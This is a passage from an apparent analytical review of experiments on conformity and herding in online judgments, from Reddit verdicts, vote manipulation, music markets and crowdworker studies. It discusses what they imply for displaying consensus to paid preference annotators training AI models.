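The way the study counts judgments can also make commenters seem to oppose the verdict when they are judging independently of it. Suppose that before an NTA verdict is shown, 40 of 100 comments say NTA, 10 say YTA and 50 give no label. Afterward, 32 of another 100 say NTA, 8 say YTA and 60 give no label. NTA has dropped from 40% to 32% of all comments, but it still accounts for 80% of the judgments. To test for anti-conformity, researchers would need to compare shares among labeled comments only and find out whether people who agreed with the verdict had become less likely to give a label.

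ESH and NAH verdicts provide the strongest evidence for anti-conformity, but a simpler possible explanation is that later commenters who chose another label judged the story much as earlier commenters had, without reacting against the tag. Even in threads that ended with an ESH or NAH verdict, these were not the most common labels in the comments before it. The winning label won because of upvotes.

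The wording of the comments adds a little support to the idea that dissenters were responding to the majority. Goglia and colleagues used a language model to detect ten social intentions, such as offering support or appealing to shared experience. Among comments written after the verdict, those that disagreed with it had 37% higher odds of expressing similarity with others and 27% higher odds of expressing power. Those that agreed had 91% higher odds of expressing trust and 46% higher odds of expressing support. Dissenting comments were not significantly more likely to express conflict.

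Persuasive language also became more common after the verdict. Dissenters may have been trying to persuade a majority they knew about. But people with a strong argument are more likely to contradict a settled verdict, so the increase could come from who chose to comment.

In any case, the comparison involves mostly different people, and the researchers themselves do not read it as causal.

### The earlier commenters had seen other judgments too

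People who commented before the verdict could already see how others had judged the post. Someone who arrived after ten hours could read hundreds of comments, most with a label or a clear opinion. On a popular post, the comment that would eventually decide the verdict might already have been at the top for most of that time.

The change at 18 hours could therefore be small whether the first few comments had a large influence or almost none, because their influence would affect judgments made both before and after that point. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment with dilemmas from the same forum by collecting blind answers first.

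### When the forum rewards dissent

Commenters may also care how others will receive their judgment. To study this, Mellody examined when comments that contradict the current consensus receive more upvotes than comments that support it. The main analysis covers 6.8 million YTA or NTA comments on posts from 2022.

For each comment, Mellody calculated how strong the consensus was when the comment appeared. The measure combined the majority's share of the judgments so far, weighted by upvotes, with the logarithm of the number of comments. A 90% majority among 500 comments counts as a stronger consensus than one among ten. Mellody then compared the scores of agreeing and dissenting comments, matched on characteristics such as length, timing and the author's previous scores.

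When the consensus was very weak (two standard deviations below average), dissenting comments scored 14% lower than agreeing ones. At one standard deviation below average, they scored 34% higher. Their advantage was 28% at average strength and 4% at one standard deviation above average, and it disappeared at two. In Mellody's view, groups first try to establish a consensus, then welcome challenges to it, and finally lose interest in whether comments agree or dissent once the matter seems settled.

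Rarity might explain part of this pattern. In the earlier version of the paper, Mellody reports that only 3.7% of the comments in the sample went against the consensus at the time. After two hundred NTA comments, a well-argued YTA may attract attention because it is the only new view. The people who post such comments may also have better arguments than average, and matching on length and past scores only partly accounts for this.

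Mellody tried to get closer to a causal answer by comparing comments from the 150 minutes before and the 150 minutes after the post's author first joined the discussion, which tends to strengthen the consensus. Dissenting comments had an average logged score of 0.74 before and 1.48 after, while agreeing comments averaged 1.51 before and 1.44 after. But posters usually join in to add information, which can make a previously unpopular verdict more convincing, so the change in scores may reflect what readers learned as well as the strength of the consensus.

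The study measures how readers reward judgments, so it cannot show that commenters changed their judgments to win upvotes. But it suggests why visible conformity might be weak on this forum. A commenter persuaded by the majority gains little from agreeing after hundreds of others have, while dissent can bring attention and upvotes.

That incentive has probably weakened by the time the tag appears on a popular post. On Mellody's scale, a thread with 1,000 earlier judgments and 95% of the weighted votes on one side is about one standard deviation above average. At that level, dissent earned only 4% more. A preference for dissent could have shaped the discussion in its first hours, but it doesn't explain well a change that begins at hour 18.

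## What do experiments in other online communities show?

Goglia and colleagues could not control when a Reddit thread received its verdict or who read it. In other online communities, researchers changed the display for randomly chosen users or items. Most found herding, meaning that people followed earlier judgments, but some of that herding came from what people looked at rather than what they thought of it.

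### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly split 101,281 comments into three groups, giving one group a false up-vote, another a false down-vote, and the third no false vote. Because the split was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average, so any later difference in votes probably came from the false vote.

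A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally vote a comment up, between 6 and 7 would after a false up-vote.

False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also extra up-votes from users who apparently wanted to correct the score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the two reactions canceled out in the final ratings. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that this asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users already tended to be positive, and the researchers did find a general tendency to vote up.

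A false vote could raise a score by changing people's opinions or by drawing in people who would not otherwise have voted. Both kinds of false vote increased voting. But Taylor says the team found little evidence that these votes attracted a different type of voter, and that the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect.

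Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program cast random votes on new posts and comments, immediately or after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the average final score by 11% and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. Across 96,486 comments, an up-vote had no significant effect on the average final score, while a down-vote lowered it by 37%.

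For comments, this is almost the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found. The way the two sites order comments may explain why. The site in the earlier study listed them by recency, so an extra vote could not move a comment up or down the page. Reddit ranks comments partly by votes and by default shows only the top 200 in a thread, so a single early down-vote could hide a comment. Glenski and Weninger think greater visibility also explains most of the gain for posts. Their experiment is therefore weaker evidence that votes changed anyone's opinion.

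Another problem with the comment results is that the groups may not have been comparable. The program should have put about a third of the comments in each group, but 35,704 received an up-vote and only 28,952 received no vote. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large in a sample of this size, so either the assignment went wrong or more comments dropped out of one group than another. The three groups of posts were nearly equal in size.

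### Download counts and song choices

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

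The researchers split the people who saw counts into eight separate "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts. If the counts had no influence, a song's success should have varied between worlds only by chance.

They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who saw download counts got a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports the main results, including the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all.

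| Layout | Inequality without counts | Inequality with counts | Average difference in a song's share without counts | Average difference in a song's share between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column, most downloaded first | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

The differences are in percentage points of all downloads. The researchers randomly split the people who saw no counts into groups and compared those groups. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2%, so a difference of 1.3 points is large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the others varied widely.

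The grid gives the cleaner estimate of the counts' influence because popular songs had no advantage in position. In the column, popular songs had better positions as well as higher counts, and the effect on inequality was about three times as large.

Even in the grid, the counts may not have changed what people thought of the songs. Krumme and colleagues divide each choice into two steps, deciding to listen to a song and then deciding to download it. They argue that the counts made people more likely to listen to popular songs but didn't affect whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

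Their evidence is partly indirect. They plot data from participants who saw no counts, so the data cannot show whether counts would have affected the second step. A simulation in which counts influence only what people listen to provides better support. It produced inequality of 0.40 for the grid and 0.52 for the column, close to the real figures, although they had tuned the strength of the influence to fit. If they are right, a display can make total downloads much more unequal without changing anyone's opinion of a song they have heard.

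In a later study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not become real for the market as a whole.

In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) showed ten science stories to 1,621 unpaid volunteers. Bars showing how many people had recommended each story increased inequality among the stories, regardless of their order. With the bars visible, ranking stories by the share of readers who recommended them made success more predictable than ranking them by their number of recommendations.

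### An experiment in which popularity had no effect

*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) tested several displays on 1,107 participants, almost all of them university students. In a supervised computer lab, they could listen to ten American hits from 1968 and had €1.98 to spend on up to two of them. The control group saw no information about popularity. Other groups saw star ratings, download counts or, after their first download, a recommendation for a second song. The stars and counts reflected the control group's choices.

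None of these displays significantly changed any song's share of the downloads. Students who saw download counts listened more, 14.6 times on average compared with 13.0 in the control group, but made much the same choices. Position mattered more, as the songs at the top attracted a larger share of the listening when students saw a scrolling list with only three songs visible at a time.

The researchers suggest that people rely on popularity when they have too many options to examine, and that these students could make up their own minds because they had only ten songs and an average of almost 17 minutes. This is plausible, but the experiment differed from the earlier music website in several ways at once, including the number of songs, the use of money and the presence of supervisors. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with free downloads to see whether paying made a difference.

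The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The control group made about 390 downloads, and the group that saw download counts made about 320. By a rough calculation, a song with a tenth of the downloads would have needed its share to rise or fall by more than 6 percentage points to pass the researchers' significance test. The groups also differed in timing and gender balance. The control group finished first, because its choices supplied the ratings for the others, and 52% of its members were women, compared with 29% of the group that saw counts.

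### Ratings and forecasts

Ratings and forecasts are closer to the numerical anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman studied, because the person gives a number after seeing one. In *Is seeing believing* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film recommendation system to rate films again while it displayed a predicted rating. The researchers had falsified some of the predictions. Users' ratings moved toward the prediction whether it was genuine or false, although users could sometimes tell that something was wrong. Such systems calculate predictions from other people's ratings, so the display resembles a model's suggested label more than a vote share.

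Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Users normally saw each other's estimates before making their own. In 2015 the site hid those estimates from randomly chosen users for certain companies. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the estimates. Across 103 earnings announcements, forecasts were 11% less spread out when users could see others' estimates, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

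After users submitted a blind forecast, the site showed them the other estimates and let them revise it. In a pilot covering 13 announcements, the revisions closed about half the gap between a user's blind forecast and the consensus, on average. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because the pilot had no control group that forecast again without seeing the other estimates. But when Da and Huang repeated the calculation with the Wall Street consensus, which users could see all along, they found no significant movement toward it. If users had only been reconsidering their forecasts, they would probably have moved closer to that figure too.

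Estimize rewarded accuracy, so users had a good reason to take other users' estimates seriously. But the site began hiding those estimates from everyone in November 2015, after the experiments suggested that blind forecasts gave a more accurate average.

Blind users were also more likely to submit a forecast. This fits Goglia and colleagues' suggestion that people lose interest in judging once they know what the majority thinks, but the experiment did not test why some users submitted no forecast.

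### Why was there so little convergence on Reddit?

Part of the contrast may arise because Muchnik and colleagues report a relative increase, while Goglia and colleagues report a change in percentage points. The 32% increase that Muchnik and colleagues found would be only 1.6 percentage points if 5% of viewers normally voted a comment up. Goglia and colleagues estimated that matching judgments jumped by 1.26 percentage points after a YTA verdict. The two figures measure different things, but similar behavior could produce both.

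The Reddit verdict also had less room to change the result because earlier readers had chosen it. Suppose 80% of readers would say NTA without seeing a tag, and a tag sways one in ten of the people who would otherwise contradict it. An NTA tag could affect only the other 20%, raising support for NTA by 2 points. A randomly assigned YTA tag could affect the 80%, lowering support for NTA by 8 points, four times the effect from an equally persuasive tag. This could help explain why accurate popularity information had no effect in the student experiment while false votes and reversed song rankings had clear effects. To test this, researchers would have to show similar readers true and false versions of the same tag.

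Timing is another possible explanation. A first vote may be all a reader has to go on, whereas the forum's tag appears after 18 hours of discussion. Glenski and Weninger found that up-votes on comments had no clear effect when delayed by an hour, but up-votes on posts still had an effect after the same delay. They did not test longer delays, and a late vote on a comment may have no clear effect simply because most readers have already left. Their results therefore cannot show whether an earlier tag would sway more people.

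Attention probably explains much of the herding in the song experiments, where people could not easily try everything. A verdict tag is less able to affect people through attention when they are already reading the story beside it. But attention cannot easily explain why people changed their earlier film ratings or revised a forecast they had just made.

A tag also gives people less room to adjust than a number does, because a forum user can only keep the tag or replace it. None of these experiments showed the same majority to some people as a number and to others as a verdict.

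A small test on the discussion forum LessWrong used written comments. Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes how a few authors, after publishing a post, flipped a coin to decide whether to add a positive or negative comment from a shared account. The comment began with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" and gave a generic reason. Posts with the positive comment averaged 44 points and those with the negative one averaged 21, but there were only 17 posts, and one with 120 points accounted for much of the gap. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

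Most of the herding in these communities appeared in clicks, while Goglia and colleagues studied written comments. A vote takes a second and needs no justification, but a commenter has to give a label and usually some reasons, which may encourage independent thought. The forum's upvotes could also show herding that an analysis of comments would miss. To find out, researchers would need to hide the tag from randomly chosen readers of the same thread and record both their votes and their comments.

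## Do paid participants change their judgments when shown the majority view?

Some paid participants change their judgments when they see the majority view, but most keep their first answer. Researchers can ask paid participants for a judgment before showing them the majority view, which most of the online experiments did not do. The largest experiment with paid participants used dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, and the one closest to preference labeling had people choose between two pictures.

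### An experiment with 135 dilemmas

Chen and colleagues recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants earned £1.95 for a survey that typically took 14 minutes. The researchers chose 135 posts from the forum, each with at least 50 verdicts, and favored divisive ones. In 105 of them, between 30% and 50% of commenters disagreed with the majority. The researchers merged the forum's labels into two verdicts, which held the poster either at fault (YTA or ESH) or not at fault (NTA or NAH).

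Each participant judged two randomly chosen dilemmas. They gave a verdict, rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain", and then did one of four things before answering both questions again:

- **Vote shares.** They saw what percentage of Reddit commenters agreed and disagreed with their verdict.
- **Certainty.** They saw what percentage of commenters on each side sounded certain, but not how large each side was.
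- **Both.** They saw the vote shares and each side's certainty.
- **Control.** They picked a topic label for the dilemma and saw nothing about other people's views.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 540 people each. The displays used percentages, short descriptions and pictures of 100 human figures, without any of the commenters' arguments. A language model rated how certain each commenter sounded, and the researchers counted only the top rating as certain.

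### Changed verdicts and changed confidence

Chen and colleagues count a judgment as "weakened" if the participant changed the verdict or kept it with less confidence, and as "strengthened" if the participant kept it with more confidence. Showing participants the vote shares tripled the rate of weakening, from 5.3% to 15.9%, but these rates combine changed verdicts with verdicts kept with less confidence.

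| Display | Changed verdict | Same verdict, less confident | Weakened (total) | Strengthened | Strengthened, if confidence could still rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Vote shares | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 25.9% |
| Certainty | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.8% | 25.6% |
| Both | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Every column except the last shows percentages of all judgments in the group. The last column leaves out the 55% of judgments that began at the top of the confidence scale.

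The share of changed verdicts rose by 5.7 points (rough 95% interval 3.7 to 7.7), which accounts for slightly more than half of the extra weakening caused by vote shares. This increase matters most for a binary preference label, because a drop in confidence alone would not change the label.

A graded scale would record much more change. Chen and colleagues note that two verdicts with four levels of confidence resemble an eight-point scale, like the one in the early Anthropic interface. After participants saw vote shares, 27.6% of judgments changed in verdict or confidence, compared with 9.1% in the control group. Many of these changes were increases in confidence, which also count as anchoring if the person has just learned that most people agree. An annotator with a mild preference for poem B could report a strong one after seeing that 80% of others chose it.

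Showing certainty alongside the vote shares reduced the effect on verdicts from 5.7 points to 2.0, but almost as many people lost confidence as when they saw vote shares alone. Showing certainty changed some verdicts even when participants could not see which side had the majority.

### The minority moved more

Participants who saw only vote shares weakened 27.3% of their judgments when most commenters disagreed with them and 7.9% when most agreed. Among judgments where confidence could still rise, it rose in 35.1% when most commenters agreed and 14.4% when most disagreed.

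Chen and colleagues randomized the kind of display and the dilemmas, but they used the real vote shares from Reddit. Some of the minority's change in judgment is therefore probably regression to the mean, and the paper does not split the control group to show how much.

The control group's overall rate still limits how much of that movement could have happened without the vote shares. In the control group, 57 of 1,070 judgments weakened. Because assignment was random, about 440 of the 1,070 were probably minority judgments, the same proportion as in the vote-share group. Even if all 57 weakened judgments were among those 440, only 13% of minority judgments would have weakened without the vote shares. Apart from sampling error, showing the vote shares therefore raised the rate of weakening among minority judgments by at least 14 percentage points.

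The effect on majority judges is less clear. By the same reasoning, between 0% and 9% of their judgments would have weakened if they had not seen the vote shares. The observed 7.9% falls within that range, so seeing the vote shares could have made their judgments either more or less likely to weaken.

In Chen and colleagues' model for vote shares alone, each extra 10 points of opposition was associated with about 57% higher odds of weakening. The shares were not randomized, so the larger opposition may not have caused the increase.

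### Does certainty protect a minority?

When participants saw only how certain each side was, they weakened 18.5% of their judgments if the other side sounded more certain and 5.3% if their own side was at least as certain. When they also saw vote shares, people in the majority weakened 11.7% of their judgments if their side was less certain and 4.0% if it was not.

Chen and colleagues' comparison within the minority gives little support for their suggestion that confidence among like-minded people may help minorities resist the majority. When participants saw both kinds of information, 18.1% of minority judgments weakened if the participant's side was at least as certain as the other, and 20.3% weakened if it was less certain. The difference was not statistically significant.

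Both figures are lower than the 27.3% for vote shares alone, but only the 18.1% figure differed significantly from it after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler explanation is that the extra percentages drew attention away from the vote shares, whichever side was more certain. This is uncertain too, because participants' explanations mentioned the vote shares almost as often in the fuller display (29%) as when they appeared alone (32%).

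### What participants said about their reasons

Participants had the option to explain each final judgment and did so 64% of the time. One person who became less sure wrote that "the way the audience is split almost 50/50 leaves me a little uncertain". Another kept the same verdict and wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." When participants mentioned the information on the screen, they treated it as relevant in 60% to 81% of those explanations, depending on the display.

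This is consistent with informational influence, but participants chose whether to explain themselves, and people don't always know why they changed their minds. Chen and colleagues say they cannot use the explanations to separate conformity from other causes.

In feedback at the end of the survey, some members of the control group asked why they had to repeat a judgment without any new information. Participants who saw a display could more easily guess the reason, and comparing them with the control group cannot correct for this difference.

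### Choosing between pairs of pictures

In *To Switch or Not To Switch*, Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011) ran an experiment much closer to preference labeling. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for money, and paid 35 cents for each valid response. Some workers saw pairs of baby photos and chose the baby who would look cuter on a product label. Others recommended one of two loveseats for a friend's living room. As with the goldfish poems, these choices had no correct answer, and workers made half of them in less than about four seconds.

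Workers later saw some of the same pairs again, with votes the researchers had made up. On the pairs used to measure influence, the votes always opposed the worker's first choice, by about 2, 5, 10 or 20 to 1 (majorities of 67%, 83%, 91% and 95%). At 5 to 1, for example, a worker might see that 31 people agreed and 156 disagreed. Other pairs came with balanced or supportive votes.

The researchers varied how soon the pair reappeared. Some workers saw it again immediately, while others judged an average of 11 or 12 different pairs first and then saw the original two pictures in swapped positions. A control group also judged the pair twice on the delayed schedule, but without seeing any votes.

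| When the pair reappeared | Reversed after seeing votes | Reversed without votes | Effect of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 14.1% | No control group | Unknown |
| After other pairs | 32.5% | 10.1% | 22.4 points |

According to the paper's abstract, the influence was stronger after a delay (22.4%) than immediately (14.1%). But only the 22.4% has the control group's rate subtracted, so the 14.1% should be compared with the raw delayed rate, 32.5%. Delay still seems to have mattered, because even the net delayed rate is higher than the raw immediate rate. This fits the idea that people tend to stick with an answer they have just given.

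The immediate effect is hard to estimate because of how the researchers screened their data. To catch careless workers, they showed one pair twice in a row with the pictures swapped and excluded anyone who gave different answers. This check removed 107 of the original 600 responses and helped reduce the final sample to 433 people. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the excluded workers may have sincerely regretted their first choice. Removing them probably lowered the switch rates, so an ordinary group of annotators might reverse more choices, whether or not they saw other people's votes.

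An advantage of the invented votes over Chen and colleagues' true vote shares is that every worker, not just those with unusual first answers, faced opposition on the measured pairs, whichever picture they had chosen.

### A larger majority was not always more persuasive

Workers were most likely to reverse their choice when the opposing majority was moderate. The 20-to-1 majority persuaded fewer of them than majorities of 5 or 10 to 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may resist when a near-unanimous crowd seems to threaten their freedom to choose, or may vote with the minority to shift the average as much as possible.

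Disbelief seems just as likely, since a worker who had hesitated between two baby photos might doubt that 181 people preferred one and only 9 the other. The experiment didn't measure any of these motives. Zhu and colleagues report no statistical test of the decline at 20 to 1, and each worker gave only one measured answer at each ratio.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the rising trend in Chen and colleagues' data, because most of their dilemmas were closely divided and participants rarely saw majorities as large as 95%. For annotation, the safest reading is that a two-thirds majority can already sway people, but the effect may not keep growing as the majority approaches 100%.

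### Recommendation counts and reading effort

Everyone in the two experiments so far had answered before seeing the display, but Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tested people who had not yet answered. They paid Mechanical Turk workers 12 cents to look through a list of 100 science stories and recommend the ones about important topics. Of the 1,708 workers, 813 saw how many earlier workers had recommended each story. These counts were genuine and began at zero.

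Popular stories might have attracted more recommendations because they were better or closer to the top of the list. To allow for this, the researchers used workers who saw the stories in random order without counts. From their choices, they estimated each story's appeal and the chance that a worker would look at each position:

chance of a recommendation = story's appeal × visibility of its position

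They then compared this prediction with what happened when workers could see the counts. Relative to the prediction, stories with counts in the top quarter of the range received about twice as many recommendations as those in the bottom quarter. Appeal and position mattered more. Average appeal was about three times as high in the top quarter of stories as in the bottom quarter, and average visibility was about four times as high in the best quarter of the list as in the worst. Very high counts were also rare. A story with a count appeared in a worker's list roughly 81,000 times, and the count was in the top quarter of the range only 165 times.

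Krumme and colleagues argued that download counts affect which songs people try, but not whether they download a song after hearing it. Hogg and Lerman found that counts also affected whether people recommended a story after opening it. Among workers who opened the full text, the chance of recommending the story rose from 50% without counts to 66% with them. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared recommendations for the same story, so it was not only due to workers opening better stories.

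Part of the increase may still come from differences in who opened each story. Among workers who opened any stories, those who saw counts opened an average of 2.5, compared with 4.3 for those who did not see counts. Workers who saw counts may have opened only the stories they already expected to recommend. Comparing results for the same story cannot remove this problem, because different kinds of people could have opened it in each group.

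The workers who saw counts also finished about 40 seconds sooner, a reduction of 20%. Hogg and Lerman see this as a gain in efficiency, since the final vote totals matched the stories' estimated appeal about as well as before. But they estimated appeal from other workers' recommendations, so the match doesn't show that the workers judged importance well. For preference data, less reading would be a problem even if the totals looked right, because a label is meant to record what someone thought after reading both responses. The task may also have encouraged shortcuts, since the website asked workers to recommend five stories if they tried to finish too soon.

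### The display and the question may need to match

Sakamoto (2010), in *The Impact of Collective Opinion on Online Judgment*, asked whether other people's opinions change how a story seems to readers or only give them a starting number for their rating. Sakamoto paid 207 Mechanical Turk workers 10 cents to rate six stories from Digg, a news-sharing website, on a five-point scale of interest. Workers rated each story only once, so they had no earlier rating of it to defend.

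Sakamoto showed two stories without any information about other readers, to check that the groups had similar tastes. For the other four, some workers saw invented average ratings of 2 or 4, while others saw invented numbers of people who had found the story interesting, either about 80 or about 2,400. Sakamoto reversed the high and low figures for half the workers in each condition, so that differences between the stories would not look like social influence. A control group saw no figures.

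Seeing the average ratings shifted workers' own ratings in the expected direction (p = 0.017). One group even preferred the pair of stories the control group had found less interesting. Seeing the supporter counts had no detectable effect, although 2,400 supporters might seem like stronger evidence than an average rating of 4.

Sakamoto concludes that people use others' opinions as a starting point when the opinions come in the same form as the answer. A rating of 4 can guide an answer on a five-point scale, but "2,377 people" doesn't correspond to any particular point on it. Sakamoto therefore predicted that counts would influence a choice between two stories, and notes that in a 2009 experiment, reversing the counts led workers to switch which story they preferred.

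If this is right, vote shares should be especially influential when annotators choose between two responses, and average scores should matter more when they use a rating scale. But the evidence for this is weak. Each group had only about 40 people, and finding a significant effect for ratings but not for counts doesn't prove that the two effects differ. The counts were also hard to interpret, because workers didn't know how many readers had seen each story.

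### How large is the effect in paid samples?

The effect on binary choices was smallest, at 2.0 points, with Chen and colleagues' fullest display and largest, at 22.4 points, in Zhu and colleagues' delayed condition. When Chen and colleagues showed vote shares alone, the effect was 5.7 points. Part of the gap between the studies arises because Zhu and colleagues measured only people whose choice the votes opposed, while the display in Chen and colleagues' vote-share group agreed with the participant 59% of the time.

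A fairer comparison uses only people in the minority, and the published figures give a range for their switch rate. Participants who saw vote shares changed 95 verdicts. Only about 50 majority judgments weakened at all, so at least about 45 of the changes came from the minority. The minority therefore switched on 45 to 95 of its 439 judgments, or 10% to 22%. The equivalent rate for pictures was 32.5%.

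The remaining difference could have several causes. Zhu and colleagues used larger majorities, and their workers waited between answers and made choices that took only seconds. Chen and colleagues' participants read a whole story about a moral conflict and reported the highest level of confidence in more than half of their first judgments. No experiment has varied all these conditions with the same people and the same kind of task.

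Suppose 100 annotators judge the goldfish poems and 20 prefer poem A. All 100 then learn from a display that 80% of earlier annotators chose B. If the effect were as large as in the delayed picture experiment, four or five of the 20 would switch to B because of the display. On a closer pair, where 40 prefer A, about nine would switch. This assumes that the display moves no one from B to A.

People with weaker first judgments changed them more often. In Chen and colleagues' main model, participants with the highest initial confidence had 46% lower odds of weakening their judgment than those with the lowest. The link with confidence was much stronger for changed verdicts alone. In the picture experiment, the odds of reversing a first choice were about 38% higher for each extra standard deviation of time spent on it. Zhu and colleagues think people take longer when the options seem nearly equal,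 and then rely more on what others think.

These patterns fit the idea that anchoring is strongest on close pairs, but they do not prove it, because unsure people change their answers more often even without a display. Zhu and colleagues left the control group out of this analysis, and Chen and colleagues assume in their model that confidence has the same relationship with changes in every group. Researchers would have to compare confident and unsure participants within both the display and control groups to show that displays influence unsure people more.

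## How do paid annotators differ from forum users, and which way does each difference push?

Preference annotators differ from forum users in at least eight ways that could change how much a display sways them, and the differences do not all push in the same direction. No experiment described so far showed the same display to both groups, so the table gives only the expected effect on an annotator, compared with a forum user. "Measured" means researchers have varied the feature in an experiment, though not with preference annotators. "Inferred" means the direction follows from theory or related evidence. "Unknown" means there are reasons to expect either direction.

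| Feature | Forum users | Paid annotators | Expected effect on annotators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to judge | People drawn to the story | People who took the job | More anchoring | Inferred |
| Declining to judge | Can leave, or comment without a label | Often have to pick a side | More anchoring | Inferred |
| Anonymity and audience | Public comments under a pseudonym | Hidden from peers, visible to the employer | Less pressure from peers, perhaps more from the employer | Measured for peers, unknown for employers |
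| Pay and rejected work | No pay | Pay may depend on approval | More anchoring if matching others pays | Inferred; one counting experiment gave a mixed result |
| Number of items | A few posts of their choice | Often hundreds of pairs | Either direction | Unknown |
| Instructions and training | Short public rules | Guidelines and sometimes tests | Either direction | Unknown |
| Material | A moral story | Two AI responses | More anchoring on close pairs | Inferred |
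| Others' arguments | Visible in the comments | Usually absent | Less anchoring | Inferred |

### Who judges, and who can decline

Someone who comments on a forum post chose it from many, probably because they have an opinion about it. An annotator gets whichever pair comes next, including poems they would never have chosen to read. Annotators are therefore likely to have weaker opinions on average, and in the experiments with paid participants, people with weaker first judgments changed them more often.

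A forum user who can't decide may leave no label, as in about half of the comments that Goglia and colleagues collected. Annotators often lack this option. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that compare answers about long videos, required Mechanical Turk workers to choose A or B for every pair. When annotators with no preference must choose, a tag reading "Consensus: B" gives them an easy way to decide.

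Some developers have let annotators avoid stating a clear preference. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents behind six families of language models. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs before training. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to choose a response but could describe it as "negligibly better/unsure".

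### Audience, workload and training

Annotators who label alone face little peer pressure, like the people who answered privately in Asch's experiments, although their employer can see their labels. Forum users comment in public, but they can also win upvotes for an interesting disagreement, and annotators get no such reward.

Heavier workloads could make paid annotators either more or less susceptible to earlier verdicts. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 labels a week as an example of an annotator's output, whereas each participant in the moral-dilemma experiment judged two stories. Tired annotators may rely more on a tag. Repetition can also bias people even without a tag. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a worker who has read ten positive reviews in a row and overlooks that the eleventh is negative. But an annotator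 who sees hundreds of tags has many chances to notice that they are sometimes wrong.

Training gives annotators their own reasons for a choice, so someone whose guidelines put truthfulness above style can reject a popular response that contains an error. But training also suggests that there is a correct answer, so an annotator who disagrees with the consensus may conclude that they have misunderstood the guidelines. Other people's judgments can reach annotators even when they aren't displayed. For example, InstructGPT's researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, according to a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

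### The material and the missing arguments

People's preferences between AI responses can be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing models.

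Verdicts in the control group of the moral-dilemma experiment were far more stable, but those participants answered again within minutes, so the shorter delay could explain much of the difference. Moral questions don't guarantee firm opinions either, since Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot, even on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's view of whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. How close the two options are may therefore matter more than whether the task involves a moral story or a chatbot.

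Forum users can also read why others disagree with them, while an annotator who sees "80% preferred B" isn't given any reasons. A number alone should persuade less than a good argument, but how much less is unknown, because Chen and colleagues tested only displays without arguments.

### How pay for agreement can reward guessing

Paid annotators can lose income if their answers are rejected. Faltings and colleagues call rejection on Mechanical Turk a very harsh measure because the platform can exclude workers whose answers are rejected too often. Rejections can also disqualify a worker from other jobs. *PlaylistEval* admitted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and a lifetime approval rate of at least 95%, so someone with exactly 1,000 approvals would fall below that rate at the 53rd rejection. For a worker who suspects that the employer checks answers against the consensus, following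 a displayed majority is the cautious choice.

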